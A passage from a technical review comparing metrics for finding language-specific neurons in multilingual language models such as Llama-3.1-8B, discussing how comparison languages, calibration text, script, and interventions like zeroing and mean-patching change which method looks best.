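| English, Chinese, Japanese (5% each) | 0.66 |
| The same three and German (5%) | 0.84 |
| The same three and Spanish (60%) | 1.07 |
| Twenty languages (5% each) | 2.44 |

Adding Spanish raises the score because the neuron is active on both languages. Adding German also raises it, although the neuron is rarely active on German, because each extra language adds its own 5% of background activity. With twenty such languages, the background makes up 59% of the total and the neuron scores 2.44. This is worse than the 1.95 of a neuron that is equally active in seven languages and inactive in the other fourteen. The more languages a study includes, the more a good LAPE score depends on complete inactivity in the other languages.

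Extra background languages do not affect the overlap method in this way. If the neuron is either on or off, its Portuguese distribution overlaps with each of the others by 0.35, however many there are, so the neuron passes a threshold of 0.40. Adding Spanish does make the method reject the neuron, because the best split then groups Portuguese with Spanish, and Spanish overlaps with English by 0.45. The neuron's AP for Portuguese would also fall, since some Spanish texts would rank above Portuguese ones. Its PLND score would stay the same, because PLND never compares languages.

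Results from real models fit this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE finds 822 French neurons when the comparison covers seven languages and 269 when it covers 21. The Spanish count falls from 619 to 298, the Chinese count only from 715 to 681, and the English count is 61 in both cases. The larger set includes Italian and Portuguese, which are closely related to French and Spanish, and all 21 languages share the same 1% quota. The studies behind these counts also used different texts, so the choice of languages may not explain the whole difference.

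A larger set of languages also makes shared neurons more visible. The counts in the 21-language study work out to an average of about 2.2 languages per neuron, compared with about 1.5 for the original seven languages in the same model, based on the layer counts in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. In the 21-language study, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, roughly two-thirds of either set. Without Danish, many of those 290 would look much more specific to Swedish.

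### Scoring one language at a time

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* criticises LAPE for this dependence and proposes a score that considers only one language:

relevance = share of the neuron's activations above the 90th percentile

The researchers rank all neurons by this value and keep the same number of top-ranked neurons for each language. They prefer a percentile threshold to a threshold of zero because negative activations may also carry information.

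The formula in the paper takes the 90th percentile from the neuron's own activations in the same language. About 10% of any neuron's activations exceed that threshold, so every neuron would score about 10% and the ranking would be arbitrary. But the text refers to the "overall activation distribution". If this means one threshold shared by all neurons, the score ranks neurons by how often they are strongly active. The paper does list such model-wide percentiles, and in Llama-3.1-8B the 90th is 0.17 for English and 0.14 for Hindi.

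Even with a shared threshold, the score can't distinguish French neurons from generally active ones. The always-active neuron C would exceed 0.17 on every token and rank at the top of every language's list.

The researchers describe the LAPE and percentile sets as largely disjoint, based on their distribution over layers. They tested both sets on XQuAD after fine-tuning the models to answer questions in English. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when they fixed the neurons for the question's language at the average or 10th percentile of those neurons' activations in that language.

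| Model and language | Unaltered | LAPE, average | Percentile set, average | LAPE, 10th percentile | Percentile set, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 61 | 33 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 39 | 10 | 36 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 46 | 24 | 0 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The two sets clearly behave differently, but neither is consistently more important. Fixing the neurons in the percentile set at low values made Mistral Nemo fail completely, as might happen if the set contained neurons that the model needs for everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this to the percentile set did less damage than doing it to the LAPE set.

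A score that ignores other languages avoids LAPE's problem, but it measures a different property. It is better to choose the comparison languages deliberately and include close relatives of the language under study. The paper partly does this by also running LAPE on English and nine languages of India, including Marathi, which shares a script with Hindi, and Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi but has a different script.

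### Amount and source of text

Studies differ enormously in how much calibration text they use:

| Study | Text per language | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Wikipedia |
| *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* | 100 million tokens | Wikipedia |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 500 megabytes | CulturaX, a cleaned web collection |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | 100,000 tokens | Wikipedia |
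| *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* | 997 sentences | FLORES+, translated sentences |
| Kojima and colleagues | 500 texts | PAWS-X and FLORES-200 |

For LAPE, 100,000 tokens should be enough for most neurons. If the tokens were independent, an activation probability of 50% would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The real error is larger because tokens from one article share a topic, but 100 million tokens are probably far more than necessary.

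The overlap method needs more text than LAPE because it estimates 400 histogram bins instead of one proportion. Random differences between bins make a neuron's activations in two languages look less alike than they are. For two identical bell curves, the expected overlap is about 0.97 with 100,000 activations per language but only about 0.67 with 1,000. A study with a few dozen sentences per language would therefore find differences that don't exist.

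Two studies in the table allow a rough check of whether the amount of text matters. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* both apply LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with the same seven languages and Wikipedia text, but the first uses a thousand times as many tokens. The last eight layers contain 68% of the assignments in the first study and 67% in the second. The distribution of neurons across layers therefore seems stable, although the two studies could have identified different neurons.

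The source of the text could matter more than its amount, since Wikipedia has a particular style and range of topics. The researchers used Wikipedia to select the overlap method's neurons, but patching the single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss in the target language more on the translated sentences of FLORES+ (by 1.69) than on Wikipedia (by 1.20). This shows that the neurons matter beyond the type of text used to find them, but a selection based on FLORES+ might still contain different ones.

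### Language or script

If all the Hindi text in a study is in Devanagari, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters looks the same as one that responds to Hindi. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* separates the two by converting text into Latin letters, which keeps the words and their order. The researchers took translated FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages, romanised those not already in Latin script with a standard tool, and used LAPE to select neurons separately for the original and romanised texts. In another experiment, they shuffled the words in each sentence, which keeps the script but destroys most of the grammar.

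Romanising the text changed the sets of language-specific neurons far more than shuffling the words did. The Jaccard index between the original and romanised sets was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 0.60 after shuffling. For sets of equal size, these values correspond to overlaps of about 20%, 40% and 75%. The romanised sets also barely overlapped with the English set, so the model does not simply treat Latin letters as English. Even removing the accents and dots from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set.

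One objection is that the models have seen little romanised text and treat it as noise. To test this, the researchers had the models translate the original and romanised texts into English and measured how close the results were to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 for Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 for romanised Russian, so it can understand the romanised text. The evidence is weaker for Hindi, where the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and for Japanese, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.14. Unfamiliarity with romanised text may account for some of the change in those two languages.

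The set of languages compared may also affect the results. The paper describes running the whole procedure separately on each version of the texts, so in the romanised runs LAPE apparently compared eleven languages all written in Latin letters. A neuron's entropy could then change even if its response to Hindi did not. Spanish provides a partial control, because romanising leaves it almost unchanged while the languages around it change. Its original and romanised sets of neurons overlapped more than those of the other languages, which suggests that script has a large effect of its own.

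The shuffling result may also depend partly on how the sentences were split. Chinese, Japanese and Thai were among the most stable languages, often with an index above 0.7, but they are written without spaces between words. If the shuffling split sentences at spaces, it would hardly have changed these texts. Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic use spaces and were also very stable, so this can't explain the whole result.

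Script may help explain why Tibetan has more language-specific neurons than any other language in the study by Gurgurov and colleagues. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer choices per question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6% in Tibetan, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 84.7% in English, the language with the fewest neurons. A high count may therefore reflect how unusual a language's text is for the model rather than how well the model performs in that language.

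Of the seven languages in the original LAPE study, only Chinese and Japanese do not use the Latin alphabet. For these two, the score can't separate language from script. The difference between French and Spanish neurons is easier to interpret because the two languages use nearly the same letters.

### Distances, bins and reading points

Some technical choices have little effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested several for the overlap method in Llama-3.1-8B and compared the resulting single-language neurons with the original 2,972:

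| Change to the method | Neurons | Jaccard index with original set | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,972 | 1.00 | 198 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 2,999 | 0.95 | 202 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 3,066 | 0.92 | 207 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 2,970 | 0.99 | 201 |
| Average linkage | 2,939 | 0.99 | 198 |
| Complete linkage | 2,848 | 0.96 | 179 |
| Energy distance | 4,797 | 0.58 | 120 |
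| Wasserstein distance | 5,603 | 0.47 | 81 |

Average and complete linkage are alternative rules for grouping the languages. The number of histogram bins matters even less. Any number from 50 to 800 gave an index of at least 0.996, and 10 bins still gave 0.92.

Unlike the other measures, the energy and Wasserstein distances grow with the scale of the activations, so they favour neurons whose values vary widely, even if the languages are hard to tell apart. To check whether the larger sets alone explained the low selectivity ratios, the researchers kept the 2,972 neurons with the highest scores under each distance. The ratios rose to 156 and 117 but stayed well below 198.

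Where researchers read a neuron's value affects LAPE much more. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* defines a neuron as the output of the activation function, but its values seem to come from the input instead. For English in Llama-3.1-8B, it reports a 5th percentile of −0.79, well below SiLU's minimum of about −0.28. This discrepancy doesn't affect LAPE, however, because SiLU keeps the sign of its input.

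Multiplying the gate by the up projection changes the sign whenever the up projection is negative. Suppose that neuron A's up projection is positive half the time, independently of the gate. The gate is positive on 80% of French tokens, and the product is positive on half of those. The product is also positive on half of the remaining 20%, because the up projection is negative there too. This gives 50% for French, and the same calculation gives 50% for English, Chinese and Japanese. A's LAPE score therefore rises from 0.61 to the maximum of 1.39, and the neuron no longer looks specific to French.

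Real products are almost as evenly balanced in sign, but their size is still informative because neuron A would have large positive and negative values on French and mostly values near zero on other languages. The overlap method can use this difference.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measured how selectivity changes when neurons are selected from one value or the other. The researchers patched the gate activation in both cases, so any difference comes from the selection. The table gives the selectivity ratios on Wikipedia text.

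| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, gate | Llama-3.1-8B, product | SmolLM3-3B, gate | SmolLM3-3B, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 22.8 | 4.5 | 28.2 | 7.4 |
| Revised LAPE | 126.0 | 13.3 | 89.5 | 8.8 |
| Overlap | 273.7 | 193.9 | 296.5 | 187.3 |

Across Wikipedia and FLORES+, the two scores based on positive counts lost 74% to 94% of their selectivity when computed on the product, while the overlap method lost 29% to 50%.

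## Testing the metrics by intervening on the neurons

The selectivity ratios for the gate activation and the product come from mean-patching. Researchers usually defend a metric by altering the neurons it selects, so the choice of intervention can change which metric looks better. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity to test LAPE, Kojima and colleagues checked the language of generated text to test average precision (AP), and Zhao and colleagues used summaries to test PLND. Those tests differ too much to rank the three metrics, but a few later studies intervene on the neurons selected by two metrics in the same model.

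### Zeroing against mean-patching

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the results of both interventions on LAPE's neurons and on the overlap method's single-language neurons. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, on Wikipedia text in the target language. The averages cover all seven languages.

| Model and language | LAPE, zeroed | Overlap, zeroed | LAPE, mean-patched | Overlap, mean-patched |
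|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Japanese | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Japanese | 0.981 | 0.409 | 0.928 | 2.106 |
| SmolLM3-3B, average | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.85 |

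The two methods do about the same damage with zeroing in all three models, but with mean-patching the overlap method does more than twice as much as the other in two of them. Because the overlap method uses fewer neurons, it still does more damage per neuron with zeroing, though its advantage is much smaller than with mean-patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, its total damage divided by its total neurons is 1.4 times the other method's with zeroing and 3.3 times with mean-patching.

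For Japanese in Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE's set does more damage under either intervention, but it has 871 neurons, compared with 247 in the other set. In SmolLM3-3B, which set does more damage for Japanese depends on the intervention.

The results for English show why the interventions disagree. Zeroing moves a typical English neuron in the overlap method's set from 0.05 to 0, and 0 is a normal value for it on English. Mean-patching moves it to 0.69, its level on the other languages, which in effect turns it on. The rise of 1.466 from mean-patching therefore shows that the model does worse on English when these neurons behave as they do on other languages. It doesn't show that the model relies on them for English, and the rise of 0.011 from zeroing suggests that it relies on them very little.

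The paper attributes the gap between the interventions to these English neurons and describes the results for other languages as fairly similar. Its figures for Spanish don't fit that description, since mean-patching did eleven times as much damage as zeroing. This is puzzling because the Spanish neurons average −0.01 on the other languages, so both interventions move the average neuron by almost the same distance. A minority of the 616 neurons may be nearly off on Spanish but active on other languages, like the English ones, and patching may do most of its damage by turning them on.

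Researchers knew that the replacement value matters before anyone looked for language neurons. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image classifiers to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation. It also warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably harm a network drastically, whatever the unit does.

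*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes several ways to replace a unit's activation: with zero, its average, its value on another input, or its average over inputs chosen as a contrast. Mean-patching with the other languages is of the last kind. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that harms the model least. If researchers tuned these constants on the test text, the damage could not exceed that of zeroing, so the English neurons would score at most 0.011.

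No single replacement value is correct for every purpose, so a finding is more convincing if it holds with more than one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros.

### Two more cases where the value decides

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, the value the neurons are set to reverses the ranking of LAPE and the percentile score. In the earlier XQuAD comparison, the unaltered Mistral Nemo scored 39%. Fixing its Vietnamese neurons at their averages gave 42% for LAPE's set and 11% for the percentile set, while zeroing them gave 13% and 39%. A researcher who used only zeroing would conclude that LAPE had found the important neurons, while one who used only averages would conclude that the percentile score had.

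Across both models and all three languages in that test, zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered accuracy by 9 to 33 points, while zeroing the percentile set never lowered it by more than 5. The paper's conclusion that zeroing does not degrade performance much therefore holds only for the percentile set and for LAPE on XNLI, where the loss was at most 1.5 points. These accuracy tests also cover only the language whose neurons the researchers changed, so they show how much the neurons matter for that language but not whether they matter for others.

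Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo 70 English questions and switched off the neurons of one major language after another, to see which language the models would fall back on. Setting the neurons to zero did not have the effect they wanted, so they used −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. Both values are far below SiLU's minimum of about −0.28. If they set them after the activation function, as their description implies, each neuron's negative activation was several times larger than any it could produce in normal use. The models did move from English towards Spanish, French, Russian and other languages, but this is weak evidence about what happens when the neurons are merely absent.

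### Is mean-patching circular?

The overlap method selects neurons whose activations differ between languages, and mean-patching shifts each neuron's activation by that same difference. The overlap method might therefore perform best only because patching changes its neurons the most.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* drew random neurons from outside the selected sets, with the same number in each layer as the language neurons. It pushed each random neuron away from its target-language average by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, as far as the language neurons move. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.198 for the language neurons. Pushing the random neurons half as far raised it by 0.006. In SmolLM3-3B, the full push raised the loss by 0.010 nats for the random neurons and 1.395 for the language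 neurons.

This answers the simplest form of the objection, because a large push in standard deviations is not enough to cause the damage. But two neurons pushed by the same number of standard deviations can move very different distances. A typical French neuron in Llama-3.1-8B moves by about 1.2, while about 95% of the model's gate activations on English lie between −0.28 and 0.18, according to the percentiles in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Two standard deviations of an ordinary neuron are therefore probably a much shorter distance. A control with equal absolute distances, or equal changes in the layer's output, would be stricter.

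In the control, patching random neurons also harmed all languages equally, by 0.013, while patching the language neurons harmed the other languages by only 0.006. Mean-patching itself explains part of this difference. Neuron C from the invented example is near 3 on French and near 1 elsewhere. Patching it to 1 hardly changes it on English text, so this does little damage there even if the model needs C for English. A random neuron behaves much the same in every language, so moving it away from its French average also changes it on English text. Low damage to other languages is therefore weaker evidence of specificity under mean-patching than under zeroing, which would take C from 1 to 0 on English.

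The selectivity ratio also depends on the averaging method. The paper defines it as the sum of the on-target damage over all languages, divided by the sum of the average off-target damage. For the overlap method in Llama-3.1-8B, this gives about 1.20 / 0.006, or 198. Another table gives 273.7 for what appears to be the same set and test, possibly because it averages seven separate ratios. Such an average can be much larger than the ratio of the sums. For example, if one language has damage of 1.5 on target and 0.002 off target, and another has 0.5 and 0.02, the separate ratios are 750 and 25. Their average is 388, but the ratio of the sums is 91. Either figure can be used to rank methods, as long as it is the same one for every method.

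### Reading and mathematics

The overlap paper also measures accuracy after mean-patching on the Belebele reading test (900 questions per language) and on the MGSM mathematics problems, which cover five of the seven languages. The table gives the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, for the language whose neurons the researchers patched.

| Method | Belebele, Llama-3.1-8B | Belebele, SmolLM3-3B | MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B | MGSM, SmolLM3-3B |
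|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 | 2.46 | 6.96 | 3.60 |
| Revised LAPE | 1.22 | 1.25 | 4.40 | 0.72 |
| Overlap, single-language | 4.94 | 5.56 | 9.44 | 7.76 |

Accuracy in the other languages fell by less than one point on average in every case. The neurons found by the overlap method therefore affect the model's answers as well as its next-token prediction, although the effects are modest. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47.0% of the Belebele questions correctly before the intervention. Guessing gives 25%, so a drop of 4.94 points is 22% of the margin above guessing. Over all seven languages, 612 answers went from right to wrong and 301 went from wrong to right.

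English accounts for much of the difference between the methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching LAPE's 61 English neurons lowered English accuracy by 0.33 points on Belebele and 0.40 on MGSM, while patching the overlap method's 188 lowered it by 6.56 and 12.00. Without English, the average drops on MGSM are nearly equal, at 8.6 points for LAPE and 8.8 for the overlap method. On Belebele, the overlap method still causes the larger drop, 4.7 points compared with 3.1, and in SmolLM3-3B it causes the larger drop on both tasks.

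LAPE does better on Chinese, with drops of 3.33 and 8.00 points in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.11 and −0.40 for the overlap method. The researchers again left out the multi-language neurons, which make up most of the overlap method's Chinese set.

None of these tests used zeroing. Zeroing would probably have removed most of the overlap method's lead for English, since zeroing those neurons hardly changed the loss.

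### Steering away from English

The overlap paper also tests whether intervening on the neurons can change the output language. The researchers mean-patched the neurons of the original language and fixed those of the new language at their average activation on that language. They split the overlap method's English neurons by whether their average activation on English was positive or negative. A classifier identified the language of each output. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six languages.

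| English neurons used | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE (61 neurons) | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Overlap, positive on English (68) | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Overlap, negative on English (all) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Overlap, negative on English (top 68) | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Steering with LAPE's neurons almost completely fails to move the model out of English but works best for moving it into English. The negative-region neurons show the reverse pattern. The result for the top 68 shows that the number of neurons does not explain this difference. Patching the negative-region neurons on English text raises them to the level they have in other languages, which seems to signal the model to write in a language other than English. Testing steering in only one direction would therefore give a one-sided view of both metrics.

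A second set of tests in the same paper is harder to interpret because the intervention changed along with the metric. The researchers zeroed LAPE's neurons for the original language but mean-patched the neurons found by their own overlap method. From English into other languages in Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention succeeded 0.5% of the time with LAPE's neurons, 59% with the overlap method's single-language neurons, and 87% when multi-language neurons were included. Into Chinese, the success rate was 65% with LAPE's neurons and 14% with the single-language neurons. Adding the multi-language neurons raised the overlap method's rate to 76%, although LAPE's was still higher when the original language was French, Vietnamese or Indonesian.

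How researchers change the neurons can matter as much as which ones they choose. In the six-question test by Gurgurov and colleagues, with a quota of 5%, adding the target language's averages succeeded 55% of the time when the researchers turned off the original language's neurons and 43% when they left them on. Using those averages as replacements instead lowered the rates to 43% and 33%.

### LangSpec-F1 and the results for CRANE

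Le and Li reduce each intervention to a single score, LangSpec-F1. Let D be the drop in the target language, M the largest drop in any other language (with improvements counted as zero) and S the unaltered model's score in the target language. Then

precision = D / (D + M)

recall = D / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers zeroed neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and tested the model on MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the Vietnamese version of Belebele. All three tests give four answer choices per question. As a control, they zeroed equally large random sets of neurons. These neurons weren't chosen for any language, so a random set's language label only indicates which drop in score counts as on-target.

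| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | – |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.00 |
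| Random, English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 0.06 |

CRANE's best result is for Vietnamese, where accuracy fell by 14.9 points. The next largest drop was 10.6 points, in English. Precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and the score is 0.47.

In Chinese, the random set scores about twice as high as CRANE, although Le and Li say that CRANE consistently scores higher than both LAPE and random masking. CRANE's Chinese neurons also matter more for Vietnamese than for Chinese. Random sets outscore LAPE in all three languages, which is possible because the score increases with the size of the damage as well as its selectivity. LAPE's neurons hardly affect these tests, whereas a random set includes some neurons that the model uses for everything.

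A set of neurons can get a good score with little selectivity. Zeroing the English set lowered the model's scores in English and Vietnamese by 24% of the original, yet the set still scored 0.33. A mask that reduced the model to guessing in all three languages would score even higher for English, at 0.53.

Guessing gives 25%, so the 22.3% for Vietnamese is below chance. With 900 questions, the difference is small enough to be luck, and the model was probably guessing. The unaltered model was only 12.2 points above chance, so part of the 14.9-point drop can't represent lost ability. Counting the drop only down to 25% lowers the score from 0.47 to 0.41. The Vietnamese mask also removed about half of the model's margin over chance in English and two thirds of it in Chinese.

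The results for the same neurons were very different when the model wrote answers, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the grade from 1.93 to 1.71 in Vietnamese but from 3.23 to 2.13 in English, and LangSpec-F1 fell to 0.13. Vietnamese grades were already close to the minimum, but zeroing the English or Chinese neurons still lowered them more than zeroing the Vietnamese neurons did. CRANE still beat random masking for all three languages on this task.

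The strongest evidence for CRANE comes from LLaMA-2's chat version, in which Le and Li zeroed the neurons they had found in the base model. Vietnamese accuracy fell by 12.0 points, from 40.7% to 28.7%, while English fell by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. The effect is much more selective than in the base model, even though the score is slightly lower, at 0.43. Le and Li don't report results for random sets of neurons in the chat model for comparison.

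### Amplifying the neurons

Researchers can also test a metric by increasing the activation of the neurons it selects. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* does this in 18 languages and six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families. It compares the neurons LAPE selects with its own baseline, which selects neurons whose activation is always positive on a language, regardless of their activation on other languages.

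The first test uses facts with a different answer word in each language. For each incomplete sentence, the researchers compare the log-probability of the answer in the target language with that of the answer in the sentence's own language:

gap = log p(target answer) − log p(original answer)

The Language Steering Shift is the share of sentences on which the intervention raises this gap. When the researchers started from Indonesian and fixed LAPE's neurons for another language at their highest value in that language, the shift averaged 89% to 92% in the three smaller models. But a tiny rise counts as much as a large one, and a score of 100% doesn't mean the model would answer in the target language. Random changes would score around 50%, so the 48% for Malay in the small Qwen model is no evidence of steering.

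This test gives another reason to doubt that zero means "off". Setting the English neurons to zero on Indonesian sentences was meant to deactivate them, but it raised the gap in favour of English in 84% to 100% of cases. This is probably because these neurons' activations are usually slightly below zero on Indonesian, so setting them to zero increases them.

On average, LAPE's neurons steered better than the unfiltered ones. They also did better in translation from English when the prompt did not name the target language. Amplifying LAPE's Indonesian neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 raised the BLEU score for Indonesian from 1.1 to 25.0. When the prompt named Indonesian, the score rose only from 21.3 to 23.4, so the amplification mostly affected which language the model wrote in. Amplifying the unfiltered neurons often lowered translation scores.

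Amplification can measure selectivity too. On XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, amplifying a language's own LAPE neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

These results show that filtering by entropy helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from selecting better neurons. The unfiltered sets are much larger and overlap more between languages, and changing more neurons can be harmful in itself. Comparing sets of equal size would separate the effect of better selection from the effect of changing fewer neurons.

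### What a neutral test would hold fixed

Researchers who had proposed one of the competing methods ran most of these comparisons. The overlap method, CRANE and the percentile score were each compared with LAPE in the paper that introduced the newer method, and Tang and colleagues had likewise compared LAPE with other methods when they introduced it. The amplification study is an exception because it proposed a steering score, not a new way to select neurons. Testing one's own method doesn't make the result wrong, but the researchers chose the intervention, the languages and the size of the sets, and each of these choices can change which method performs best.

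A neutral test would have every metric rank the same units, such as the gate outputs of one model, using the same calibration texts, and would take the same number of neurons per language from each ranking. It would also treat neurons shared between languages the same way for every metric, because a Chinese set that excludes the neurons shared with Japanese will look weaker than one that includes them. The test would then apply the same interventions to every set, including at least zeroing and mean-patching, and report the damage in every language on texts not used to select the neurons.

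The overlap paper comes closest to a controlled comparison of the metrics. Its methods rank the same units on the same texts, and one of its tests also equalises the total number of neurons. In that test, which uses mean-patching, the overlap method's selectivity ratio on Wikipedia text was 4 to 8 times LAPE's in Llama-3.1-8B and 20 to 32 times LAPE's in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 1.1 to 1.9 times the ratio for the revised LAPE score. Repeating the test with zeroing, and with neurons chosen by AP, PLND and CRANE, would show how much of the overlap method's lead is due to the metric.
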